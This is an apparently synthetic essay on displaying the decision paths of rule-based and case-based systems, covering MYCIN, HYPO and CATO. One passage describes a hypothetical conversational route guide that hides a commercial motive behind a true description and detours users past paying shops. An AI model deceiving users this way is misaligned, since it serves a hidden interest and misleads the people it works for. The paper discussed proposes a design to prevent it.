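# Showing non-specialists how rule-based and case-based systems reach decisions

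## What a decision path is and what a display of it can show

Computer programs now help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and which diagnosis a doctor considers. Two long-established kinds do this in a way that a person can, in principle, follow. A rule-based system applies explicit if-then rules to the facts of a case. A case-based system compares a new case with stored past cases and their outcomes. Rule-based medical programs date from the 1970s, whereas Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, still called reasoning from cases a recent approach. Some systems combine the two.

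In both rule-based and case-based systems, the decision path is the sequence of tests, rules or comparisons that led from one set of facts to one decision. Work on law and computing uses the term slightly more technically. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), each element of a decision path has a piece of evidence, a criterion, and the consequence that follows if the criterion applies. A developer can then trace which criteria the facts met at each step and explain the result to the user.

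In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the first fifteen years of work on the subject, Southwick (1991) gave several reasons for showing the decision path: to assure users that a conclusion is sound, to persuade them of an unexpected one, to train people, and to help programmers find mistakes. These aims can conflict. Southwick warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposed a stricter test of a good explanation, which is whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it.

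Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, describe each decision of a rule-based system as a single path through a tree, which an expert can report in full. They add that the system remains a black box to the person entitled to an explanation if that person cannot understand the report. Whether the person understands a decision therefore depends a lot on what they are shown.

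### One claim and three rules

Suppose that a council pays a winter heating grant. Nora, who applies for it, is 71, has a monthly income of £1,050 and holds £6,000 in savings. The council's program contains three rules:

1. If the claimant is 67 or older, then the claimant is of pension age.
2. If monthly income is below £1,200 and savings are below £10,000, then the claimant has low means.
3. If the claimant is of pension age and has low means, then the grant is payable.

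The program refuses any claim for which it cannot derive "payable".

One way to run these rules is forward chaining, which starts from the facts and works towards conclusions. Nora's age satisfies Rule 1, so she is of pension age. Her income and savings satisfy Rule 2, so she has low means. Those two conclusions satisfy Rule 3, so the grant is payable. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter about an early medical program, gives the general pattern: if A then B, if B then C, A is known, therefore C.

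Backward chaining starts from the question and works towards the facts needed to answer it. The University of Texas at Austin lecture notes *Rule-Based Expert Systems* give a short procedure for it. To establish a goal, the program first looks for it among the known facts. If it isn't there, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If there is no such rule, it asks the user. For Nora the goal is "payable", which Rule 3 concludes. Rule 3 requires pension age, which Rule 1 determines from her age. No rule supplies her age, so the program asks for it. To establish low means, it then asks for her income and savings.

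Nora gets the grant under both forward and backward chaining. A claimant of 50 with the same finances is refused under both, but the two programs take different steps to reach that refusal, even though their rules are the same. A forward-chaining program that holds the whole application form still derives "low means" before it runs out of rules to apply. A backward-chaining program stops when the age condition fails and never checks income.

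### The same claim and four precedents

A case-based program stores past claims and measures how far each is from the new one, rather than testing the new claim against an income limit. Suppose it adds one point for each year of difference in age, one for each £50 of difference in monthly income and one for each £1,000 of difference in savings.

| Past claim | Age | Monthly income | Savings | Outcome | Distance from Nora's claim |
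|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | £1,100 | £7,000 | Paid | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| B | 70 | £1,250 | £6,000 | Refused | 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 |
| C | 58 | £900 | £2,000 | Refused | 13 + 3 + 4 = 20 |
| D | 80 | £700 | £1,000 | Paid | 9 + 7 + 5 = 21 |

Claim A is nearest, so the program copies its outcome and pays Nora. Finding the nearest past claim is called retrieval by similarity, and Claim A is the precedent, the past case that decides the new one.

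If income counts for half as much, with one point for each £100, Claim A's distance falls to 3.5 and Claim B's to 3. Claim B then becomes the precedent and Nora gets nothing, although no fact about her or the past claims has changed. Whoever set the points scale therefore made part of the decision in advance. Rissland (2006) called similarity a Cheshire-cat notion that depends on "where you want to get to".

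Past cases have advantages as explanations. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) argued that people who are unfamiliar with a system, or suspicious of it, are more likely to be convinced by factual evidence than by abstract rules. They also argued that explanations based on past cases stay simple however complex the system is. The heating grant suggests a limit. Claim A is a true record, but a screen that shows it beside Nora's claim leaves out the points scale that put A ahead of B. Nora can therefore check that the council paid Claim A, but not that A was the right claim to compare with hers.

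A case-based program can offer more than the precedent itself. McSherry (2005), writing about recommender systems, showed how a program can justify a recommendation based on incomplete information by establishing that the missing facts could not affect the outcome. Here, savings could not affect the outcome. On age and income alone, Claim A stands at 3 points and Claim B at 5. Their savings differ by only £1,000, so savings can close that gap by at most one point. Claims C and D start at 16 points and cannot catch up either. The program could drop the question about savings and still justify its answer, but it would also pay the grant to a 71-year-old with Nora's income and £500,000 in savings, who would be refused under Rule 2.

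### Computation, trace and display

The computation is what the program did. The trace is the program's record of the steps it executed. The display is what the reader sees, such as a tree, a chart, a map, a list of cases or a series of screens. Information can be lost between the computation and the trace, and between the trace and the display.

In the classic arrangement that Southwick describes, the program stores the rules it used and lets the user query them. When the program requests a fact, the user can ask WHY, and the program shows the rules that connect that fact to the goal. If it had asked for Nora's savings, it would answer that Rule 2 needs the figure to establish low means, and Rule 3 needs low means to establish that the grant is payable. Once the program reaches a conclusion, the user can ask HOW to see the rules and facts that led to it.

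A faithful record of this kind can still be hard to follow. Programmers add rules for bookkeeping or speed, and Southwick points out that these rules appear in the explanation although nobody needs them to understand the reasoning. In *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), Gilbert judged edited traces helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. The same year, Wick and Thompson argued in *Reconstructive Explanation* that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and bring in knowledge that the program never used to reach its result.

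A reorganised account of a decision may well be what readers need, but it can become less faithful even as it becomes easier to follow. Faithfulness is the degree to which a display shows what the system actually computed.

Other designers showed the steps in the order the system computed them, but in less detail. Southwick describes his own system, which worked through a benefit claim topic by topic. It announced that it was trying to show that a man named John was unemployed, asked two questions, reported success, and moved on to whether he was eligible, listing two ways he might be. Southwick thought that without such announcements, users often face a stream of seemingly unrelated questions.

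Pictures can also show a decision path. Southwick cites Steamer, a 1980s training system for propulsion engineers, as an example of a diagram whose parts light up as the program considers them. VisiRule, a commercial tool for building rule-based systems as flowcharts, applies the idea to decisions. According to the vendor's page, VisiRule's *Explainable AI*, the software can display the execution path, the trail of questions and answers so far, in the chart itself. The program mainly chains backwards, so the lit path can grow as the user answers.

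Developers can also attach text, images and video to the decision points in a VisiRule chart. The page gives the example of a refused loan, which the lender might explain in different words to the customer and to a broker. Because an author writes this text, while the highlighting comes from the execution, a correct path can carry a misleading caption.

It also matters which model's path the chart highlights. LUX's *visualization examples* show a similar chart, with red and blue dots marking the paths of the case at hand and a contrasting case. The software fits that tree to provide an explanation. When a tree is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, the dots mark a path through the surrogate, not the complex model.

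### How far a decision resembles a route

Such displays can be compared to a navigation screen. The map corresponds to the rule base or the case base, the traveller's position to the facts known so far, and the highlighted line to the decision path. When Nora enters her age, her position moves past Rule 1, and she can see that questions about money lie ahead. The comparison suits rules better than cases. Past claims can appear as places on a map with Nora's claim among them, but the distances between them depend on the points scale, so using a different scale would change the map.

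A navigation screen shows the chosen route but not the search that found it or the weights that selected it, so the likeness fails where a puzzled driver would most want help. Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is My Route Different Today?* that users of Google Maps and similar services frequently wonder why the software proposes a given route. The cause may be a street fair twenty blocks away, outside the visible part of the map.

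Schild and colleagues give every road segment *e* a free-flow travel time ℓ(*e*) and a current travel time *u*(*e*), which traffic can make longer but never shorter. The proposed route is the quickest under the current times. An explanation is a set of segments whose current times are enough to keep that route the quickest when every other segment is returned to free flow. The best explanation is the smallest such set. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they solve a relaxed version that allows partial delays and minimises the weighted total of those delays.

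In an example from Seattle, the method identifies heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge as the reason for taking the longer I-90. The bridge is on the rejected route, so a display that highlights only I-90 cannot show why it was chosen. Nora's claim has the same structure. The four points that income added to Claim B's distance secured the grant, and a display of Claim A alone does not show them.

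A route planner's weights can also hide a commercial interest. In *The Scenic Route to Deception*, Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026) distinguish why a system chose a route from how it communicates the route. They imagine a pedestrian who asks a conversational guide for a lively walk and gets a detour past shops that pay for foot traffic. The guide's description of the area as lively is true but conceals the motive. They propose that the language model only interpret the request and put the result into words, while a routing engine with explicit weights computes the path. An audit log would store the alternatives, the weights and the disclosures. The design is conceptual, and they report no trial of it with users.

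### Four questions to put to a display

Since a display can go wrong in several independent ways, "is it accurate?" is too blunt a question. Four narrower ones do better:

1. Does the display give the same output as the system?
2. Does it show the steps that the system executed?
3. Does it show which facts mattered?
4. Are the rules and the input data themselves right?

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the displayed rules give the same output as the system they describe. It doesn't measure whether they show how the system reached that output. Suppose the council prints a leaflet with a chart that checks savings first, then income, then age. The chart gives the same result as the three rules for every claimant, so its fidelity is 100%, yet the backward-chaining program starts with age. The leaflet correctly shows who qualifies but misrepresents what the program did. A high score below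 100% can also hide important errors. A leaflet that left out savings might agree with the program on 97 claims in 100 but mislead the three claimants who were refused because of their savings.

Showing the steps is different from showing the facts that mattered. Suppose a claimant is 71, with an income of £1,250 and savings of £12,000. The program tests her income, finds that Rule 2 fails, and stops. A screen that gives her income as the ground for refusal reports the steps accurately. She then cuts her working hours, applies again, and is refused because of her savings. Her income was enough to guarantee the first refusal (logicians call this a sufficient reason), but her savings would have led to refusal anyway. The Seattle explanation, by contrast, identifies the traffic that mattered but shows none of the search.

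A display can show the output, steps and relevant facts accurately and still describe a wrong decision. If the regulation sets the income limit at £1,300 but a programmer typed £1,200, every highlighted box on the path of a claimant with £1,250 would accurately show how the program reached its wrong decision. Reed and colleagues observe that when courts and regulators ask what happened and why, they want to know what *ought* to have happened, and a decision path doesn't show that. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, a paper on turning legislation into software, accordingly list traceability and links to legal sources as separate requirements. In this example, the trace leads the claimant to Rule 2, and a link to the regulation lets her compare the two limits.

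The question about rules and data also goes beyond the record of any single decision. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, distinguishes a narrow sense of explanation, which covers the decision process, from a broad one, which includes the training data and the system's performance. The four past claims show why the broad sense matters. Each record is true, and the program measures the distances correctly. But the half-million in the bank makes no difference because the council never stored a claim that failed on savings, and no display of the nearest precedent would reveal that gap.

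## MYCIN: printing the rules a medical program used

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It questioned the doctor about the patient and the laboratory results, worked out which organisms were likely causes, and recommended drugs. Its users were doctors, most of whom didn't know computing. According to Southwick, MYCIN could at first only print an English translation of the rule it was currently trying, as a debugging aid. Its designers found this insufficient, so they added a trace and the WHY and HOW commands.

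MYCIN chained backwards, like one of the two heating-grant programs, but most of its conclusions were uncertain. Each had a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the evidence, with 1 meaning a definite conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a short example rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

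The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English, including a newly added one. The doctor read a translation of the code that the program ran, so the text could not become outdated when a rule changed, as a hand-written description can.

### Up to the goal and down to the evidence

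In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN has asked 14 questions and now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Since a bare "why" can mean several things, the program first restates the question as it has interpreted it. It then replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints Rule 37. In plainer words, the rule is:

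- If the organism is gram-negative,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it can grow with or without oxygen,
- and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

MYCIN lists the first three conditions as established and the fourth as still open, so the doctor can see what depends on the answer.

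If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN explains that it needs the category because Rule 3 uses it to determine the organism's identity. The doctor can also ask HOW MYCIN established a fact. For the conclusion that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism grows only without oxygen. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

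Both commands use a record called the history tree. Each node holds a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN used to pursue it, and the reason any rule failed. The question about the hospital is below the goal of finding the category, which is below the goal of finding the identity. MYCIN answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

The record is explicit enough that a reader can check it against the rule and the facts. For example, the published drawing of the tree shows the *Neisseria* rule failing at its first condition, but in the printed exchange the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so the rule should fail at its second. This is probably an error in the drawing.

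Doctors could also ask questions in ordinary English, which MYCIN interpreted with a dictionary of about 1,400 words. In one example, a doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is *E. coli*. The answer starts from the doctor's earlier estimate of 0.3 and lists three rules that raised it to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, the program looked for what had kept the relevant rules from applying.

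### What an accurate printout left out

MYCIN's first choices against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood combined the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, point out that MYCIN's rule could select the pair but left out the reason, which an expert would know but a novice might not, that the two drugs reinforce each other. They add that MYCIN usually explained one rule at a time, so a doctor who wanted the whole argument had to ask for every rule. Users could get a summary of several steps by adding a number to the WHY command, but they seldom did.

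The certainty factors could mislead even an attentive reader. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a version of a 1983 article, that the numbers in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. They also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw 0.4 beside *E. coli* and read it as a 40% chance would be wrong, even though 0.4 was the number in the rule.

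Another of Clancey's examples concerns a patient, J. Smith. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Repeated WHY queries show that the answer will help establish whether Smith is immunosuppressed, which will help establish whether Smith has received corticosteroids, which in turn bears on which bacteria are causing the meningitis. Each step is accurate, but the printout makes it look as if the program were using the state of the patient's immune system to work out whether steroids had been prescribed.

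Steroids are one cause of immunosuppression, and immunosuppression is one way to be a compromised host. If the doctor answers "no" when asked whether the patient is a compromised host, the answers to the narrower questions must also be "no", so the doctor doesn't have to answer them. MYCIN's rule language had no label to distinguish such a shortcut from a medical inference, so both appeared in the same form.

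### Clancey's critique: the plan hidden in the order

When Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules, he expected MYCIN's existing explanations to serve as lessons. He was surprised by how little they could help a student.

Part of the trouble was the order of each rule's conditions, which MYCIN worked through as the rule's author had written them. Rule 543, which links steroids to certain bacteria, requires, in order, that the infection be meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence be available, that the meningitis be bacterial, and that the patient be receiving steroids. When Clancey traced this ordering through the whole rule base, he found a sensible plan that moves from broad questions to narrow ones: is there an infection, is it meningitis, is it bacterial, and which bacteria should treatment cover? No rule contained this plan, so MYCIN couldn't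 explain why it settled the question of meningitis before the question of bacteria.

The order of the rules themselves had no such logic. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) for no medical reason. A student watching the questions appear could not tell which parts of their order came from a doctor's plan and which came from the order in which the rules were entered.

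The medical reasons were missing too. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. A doctor who has only the printed rule doesn't learn that the danger is stained teeth, and so has no basis for making an exception when the infection might kill the child.

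Clancey therefore separated three things that a good explanation might need: the strategy for ordering the work, the structure that organises diseases and symptoms, and the support that justifies each rule. Southwick used this analysis to distinguish three types of explanation, and illustrated them with a program that blames a car's breakdown on a clogged fuel filter:

| Type | What it gives the reader | For the fuel filter |
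|---|---|---|
| Trace | The facts and rules used | The driver reported spluttering, and a rule links spluttering to the filter |
| Strategic | The plan behind the order of work | The program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there |
| Deep | The causes that make the rule true | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor |

MYCIN offered only trace explanations. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt its knowledge in NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy as separate, general rules, such as one for pursuing unusual causes of a disease. Southwick reports that if a doctor asked why a recent hospital stay mattered, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was completing the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history.

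Clancey also wrote a program to give deeper reasons. It restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible.

A deep explanation has no natural stopping point. As Clancey observed, an account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding, so the writer has to decide how much a particular reader needs. Doctors often struggled to explain rules they believed and followed, so the missing reasons were not always steps in an expert's thinking that the programmers had left out. Ten years after the article, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded such justifications as objective proof that a rule was correct. He now saw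 them as design rationales, which help people improve a model and can be given for or against the same rule.

### Recording more, summarising, or starting again

William Swartout's answer was to preserve the reasons while the program was being built. His system, XPLAIN, produced a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. As Southwick describes it, developers first supply a model of the medical facts and causes, together with general principles for achieving goals. A component called the Writer then breaks the top-level goal into smaller goals until it reaches steps the computer can execute, recording each refinement. When a doctor later questions a step, XPLAIN can use this record to explain why the program includes it.

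Of the three answers, this one gives up the least faithfulness but takes the most work in advance, because an explanation can draw only on facts that someone has put into the model. In notes on a successor system, Southwick also records that XPLAIN could handle only a limited range of questions.

BLAH, a system by J. L. Weiner, dealt with the length of explanations instead. It could summarise an entire chain of reasoning in one statement, and it kept a record of what the user already knew so that it could leave those details out. Weiner based its style on studies of how people explain their choices. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that BLAH gave the differences between alternatives before the similarities, as people do.

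Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that shows how such shortening can work. They gave each concept in a causal chain a complexity score and each user an expertise score. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and a limit two points higher. It always mentions the ends of the chain, and it can mention a very important concept that falls outside these limits.

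One of their chains has eight concepts and runs from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. A user with an expertise of 3 learns that the overactive gland causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises from 5 to 7, which adds bone breakdown (complexity 6) and increased calcium in the urine (complexity 7) to the explanation.

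The short version is still faithful to the chain, because each of its statements covers steps the chain contains. But both versions state without qualification that one thing causes the next, even though the link from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones has a certainty factor of only 0.5.

Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintain a system far better than its end-users, because they were little more than traces of detailed steps. The tetracycline rule supports their argument, since an exact trace of it tells a worried parent nothing useful. Wick and Thompson wanted explanations to be free to reorganise the program's reasoning and add to it. Their reconstructive approach treats explanation as a problem-solving task of its own.

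The drawback of a reconstructed account is that it can hide a mistake in a rule. Suppose somebody accidentally deletes the steroid condition from Rule 543. MYCIN would then suspect *E. coli* in every case of bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence. For a patient who does take steroids, a reconstructed account could explain that the drug weakened the body's defences and let the bacteria in. That would be sound medicine, but the faulty rule didn't check for steroids. For an alcoholic patient who takes none, the account could cite alcoholism, which also points to *E. coli*. The error would show only when no plausible explanation was available. A trace would print the three remaining conditions every time, and a doctor might notice that one was missing.

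An explanation can satisfy a reader without being true. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, though it remains a useful memory aid.

A reconstructed account therefore helps someone learn why a recommendation makes sense, but it is a poor way to find out whether the program went wrong. Wick and Thompson's division between engineers and end-users obscures this difference, because an end-user who contests a decision needs to know whether the program went wrong, just as an engineer does. That person needs the reconstructed account to understand the decision and access to the trace to challenge it. Experiments can test whether readers follow a conversational explanation better than a printed proof, and one of the later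 studies with lay users compared dialogue with proof trees.

### Drawing the rules as they fire

Better screens allowed designers to draw traces as well as print them. Southwick mentions KEE, a commercial tool with a graphical interface for displaying inferences, and GUIDON-WATCH, which let a user browse NEOMYCIN's knowledge and watch its tasks and goals change as it reasoned.

Engineers at NASA faced the same problem in systems intended for space. In *ATS Displays*, Selig and Johannes complained that existing tools presented too much information at too low a level, so people spent their effort piecing it together. They compared the usual text trace to a table of 100 numbers. The numbers look like noise in the table, but a graph immediately shows a wave dying away.

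Their Abstract Time Slice displays applied this idea to CLIPS, a forward-chaining tool from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Time runs down the page, with one row for each line of the text trace, and rule names appear across the top. Symbols mark when a rule becomes ready to run, runs, or stops being ready because a fact has changed. A dotted line follows a rule while it waits, and solid lines connect causes with effects.

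Selig and Johannes used the displays on a prototype for controlling drinking water aboard the planned Space Station Freedom. The patterns showed that some rules became ready and immediately dropped out again, which the developers traced to an inefficient order of actions. In another case, a rule ran with no visible effect because it was adding a fact the system already had.

These are faults a programmer wants to find. Selig and Johannes compared their user to somebody monitoring a computer network, who cares whether data are moving properly and not what the data mean. They distinguished individual facts and rules from the application's concepts, and their displays showed only the facts and rules. The graph made this detail easier to scan but did not turn it into statements about drinking water. They thought users would have to build their own pictures to do that.

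Even engineers sometimes worked faster without a graph. Boyle and Schuette, in *Debugging Expert Systems Using a Dynamically Created Hypertext Network*, recorded each CLIPS run as a set of linked cards. A user could jump from a fact to the rule that had produced it, and then to the facts that had triggered the rule. Six people used these cards for eleven debugging tasks, while six others did the tasks with KEE's graphical trace. According to the summary, the card users were significantly faster and more accurate on eight tasks, but the detailed results show a significant speed advantage on seven and a marginal one on an eighth. The KEE users were significantly faster on one task and marginally faster on another.

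Boyle and Schuette attributed the difference to weaknesses they considered inherent in graphical traces: users have to search the picture for an item, they lose sight of places they have already visited, and a small change in the run can rearrange the whole layout. Their experiment can't establish this, because it tested only one graphical tool, with six people in each group.

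## HYPO and similar-patient charts: arranging past cases on a map

Unlike MYCIN, a program that reasons from precedents has no chain of rules to print, so its designers have to show how past cases relate to the new one. HYPO, a legal program from the 1980s, arranged its cases without the kind of points scale that somebody had to choose for the heating-grant example.

Kevin Ashley built HYPO as a doctoral student of Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. It generated arguments for disputes under American trade-secret law, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO's Legacy*, calls it the most influential project in the field of artificial intelligence and law.

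Legal similarity is hard to compute because cases that courts treat alike can look very different. Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as similar to a car. They shared a danger that people couldn't see. HYPO therefore compared cases by their dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects that can strengthen or weaken a side's position. One dimension is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, since telling more of them weakens its claim to have kept a secret. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 past cases, and most cases used no more than four or five dimensions.

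### The claim lattice

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes how HYPO arranged these cases. It first listed the dimensions that applied to the new case, along with "near misses", for which only some of the required facts were present. It then put the new case at the top of a diagram called a claim lattice. Below it, HYPO grouped the past cases by the listed dimensions they shared with the new one.

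HYPO treats one precedent as more "on point" than another only if it shares everything that the other shares with the new case, and something more. Sharing a greater number of dimensions is not enough. In *USM v Marson*, a dispute over rivets that Bench-Capon discusses, one precedent (*Space Aero*) shares three dimensions with the new case and another (*Automated Systems*) shares two. Those two are not both among the three, so HYPO puts the precedents on separate branches and ranks neither above the other.

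Mathematicians call this a partial order. It means nobody has to decide how many points a bribe is worth compared with a careless disclosure, but it also means the lattice can't be read like a road map. A reader can tell which of two cases is closer to the new case only if both are on the same branch.

HYPO used the lattice to argue for both sides. In Ashley and Rissland's example, Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of copying it. Crown had installed the packs in five shops and described them to a third party, and one of its employees had discussed them with Kawneer. The argument had three turns:

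1. For Kawneer, HYPO cited *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which plaintiffs who had disclosed their secrets to outsiders lost.
2. For Crown, it replied that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, whereas Crown had told seven. It added that the plaintiff in *Data General* won after telling 6,000.
3. For Kawneer, it answered that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and Crown's had not.

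Ashley and Rissland count five outsiders in their commentary, but the printed argument gives seven, presumably because the program added the third party and Kawneer to the five shops.

The lattice also helped HYPO suggest which further fact would change the argument. *Data General* was almost on point, missing only a promise of confidentiality. When Ashley and Rissland added that promise, HYPO redrew the lattice with *Data General* closer to the new case than either of Kawneer's precedents, and Crown's position became stronger. This rearrangement is useful because it shows the reader how much depends on one fact, although Boyle and Schuette had complained that a small change in a program's run can rearrange a graphical trace.

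The real court also relied on *Midland-Ross* when it rejected Crown's claim. That is encouraging, but it is a single case that the developers chose as an illustration. Ashley and Rissland designed HYPO to present the competing arguments rather than predict the winner, because they thought such disputes seldom have one right answer. The lattice shows the material for those arguments and has no decision path that leads to a single outcome.

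### What CATO's factors changed

After Ashley moved to Pittsburgh, he and his student Vincent Aleven developed CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. It replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a recurring fact that favours one side in a type of legal case, and it is either present or absent.

Factors make cases easier to list and compare, but they leave out differences of degree. Crown told seven outsiders and the plaintiff in *Data General* told 6,000, yet a factor such as "disclosed to outsiders" would be present in both cases. Crown could no longer reply that seven is fewer than 100. Bench-Capon reports that later researchers returned to dimensions to recover these differences.

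CATO also organised its 26 basic factors under more abstract ones, which allowed it to generate arguments about whether a difference between two cases matters. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent had a confidentiality agreement, while the new plaintiff has none but did take security measures. An advocate for the new plaintiff can play down the difference, since an agreement and security measures are both efforts to keep a secret. If the new plaintiff had taken no such measures, the opponent could emphasise the difference.

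AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, a summary of research on CATO, lists eight argument moves, including these two. It also notes that instruction with CATO prepared students less well for writing a legal memo. Learning the individual moves was evidently not enough for them to write a full legal analysis.

### The nearest precedent and the one that compels the result

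Suppose a new trade-secret case has three factors. The plaintiff took security measures (p1) and the defendant bribed an employee (p2), but the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders (d1). Factors marked *p* favour the plaintiff and those marked *d* favour the defendant. The database holds two precedents, and the plaintiff won both.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Shared with the new case |
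|---|---|---|---|
| New case | p1 security measures, p2 bribe | d1 disclosure | |
| Precedent A | p1 security measures | d1 disclosure, d2 product easy to reverse-engineer | p1, d1 |
| Precedent B | p1 security measures, p2 bribe, p3 outsiders promised confidentiality | d1 disclosure | p1, p2, d1 |

B shares every factor with the new case that A does, plus the bribe, so it sits nearer to the new case in a lattice built from these factors. Counting the differences gives the same ranking, because B differs from the new case in one factor and A differs in two.

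But B does not settle the dispute, because the outsiders had promised its plaintiff confidentiality, and the defendant can argue that this promise explains the win. The defendant cannot answer A this way. A's plaintiff won with security measures alone, even though the product was easy to reverse-engineer. The new plaintiff has both the security measures and the bribe, and only the disclosure counts against them, so if A's plaintiff deserved to win, the new one has an even stronger case.

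Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. The philosopher John Horty turned it into a formal rule. Roughly as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states it, a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. After Horty, and working in the same tradition, Prakken and Ratsma developed a model of case-based argument for explaining decisions.

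In symbols, let P(*x*) be the plaintiff's factors in case *x* and D(*x*) the defendant's. A precedent *a* that the plaintiff won compels a win in the new case *n* if

P(*a*) ⊆ P(*n*) and D(*n*) ⊆ D(*a*).

The new plaintiff must have every favourable factor the earlier plaintiff had, and the new defendant must have no factor the earlier defendant lacked. Precedent A passes both tests, but Precedent B fails the first because the new case lacks p3.

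The nearest case is therefore not always the decisive one. Position in the lattice depends only on what two cases share, whereas the a fortiori rule also depends on what they don't share and which side each difference helps. The absence of p3 hurts the new plaintiff, while the absence of d2 helps. HYPO could use such differences in its arguments, but they didn't affect how near it placed a precedent. A screen that showed only the nearest precedent would show B, so the plaintiff would miss the stronger argument.

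### What the factors alone leave open

So far, every factor in the plaintiff's favour has counted as part of the reason for the earlier victory. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) calls this Horty's result model and contrasts it with his reason model, which also records the judge's reason, meaning the favourable factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the opposing factors.

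That record can change the answer. If the judge in B wrote that the security measures and the bribe were enough to outweigh the disclosure, then B compels the result too, because the new plaintiff has both factors and the defendant has only the disclosure. A reader who sees only a list of factors can't tell whether B is binding or merely similar, and so would need to read the relevant passage of the judgment.

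Precedents can also conflict. Suppose the database holds a precedent C, in which the plaintiff had p1, p2 and another favourable factor, p4, against d1 alone, but lost. The new plaintiff has a weaker case than C's plaintiff, so C compels a win for the defendant, while A still compels a win for the plaintiff. A and C conflicted before the new case arrived, because C's plaintiff had a stronger case than A's but lost.

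*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* works through a conflict like this and concludes that the facts alone leave the answer uncertain. Courts can resolve it in other ways, because one court may bind another and a later decision may overrule an earlier one. A display would therefore need to show both A and C, with the court and date of each. Showing only A would give a correct argument for the plaintiff but wrongly suggest that the law was settled.

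### A map on which direction matters

A map can represent a fortiori reasoning if its axes have legal meaning. Bench-Capon illustrates this with the American rule that police may sometimes search a car without a warrant. One axis is urgency, which ranges from an object that cannot move to a car travelling on a highway. The other is privacy, which ranges from something in plain view to an intimate body search.

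On this map, urgency increases to the right and privacy increases upwards, and a point marks a search that a court allowed without a warrant. Any search to the lower right of the point was more urgent and less intrusive, so the argument for allowing it is at least as strong, however far away it lies. A search just to the upper left may be much closer, but the precedent doesn't help the police there because that search was less urgent and more intrusive. For a search to the upper right or lower left, one dimension favours the police and the other doesn't, so both sides have an argument.

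On this map, the reader needs to look at direction before distance. This kind of map works only for a few dimensions. Bench-Capon divides each axis into three bands, which gives nine areas on the page. A third dimension would turn the page into a cube with 27 compartments, and he observes that further dimensions make it very hard to draw. HYPO has 13 dimensions, too many to draw this way. To map cases with many attributes, designers usually have to give up meaningful axes and show distances instead.

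### Similar patients around a target

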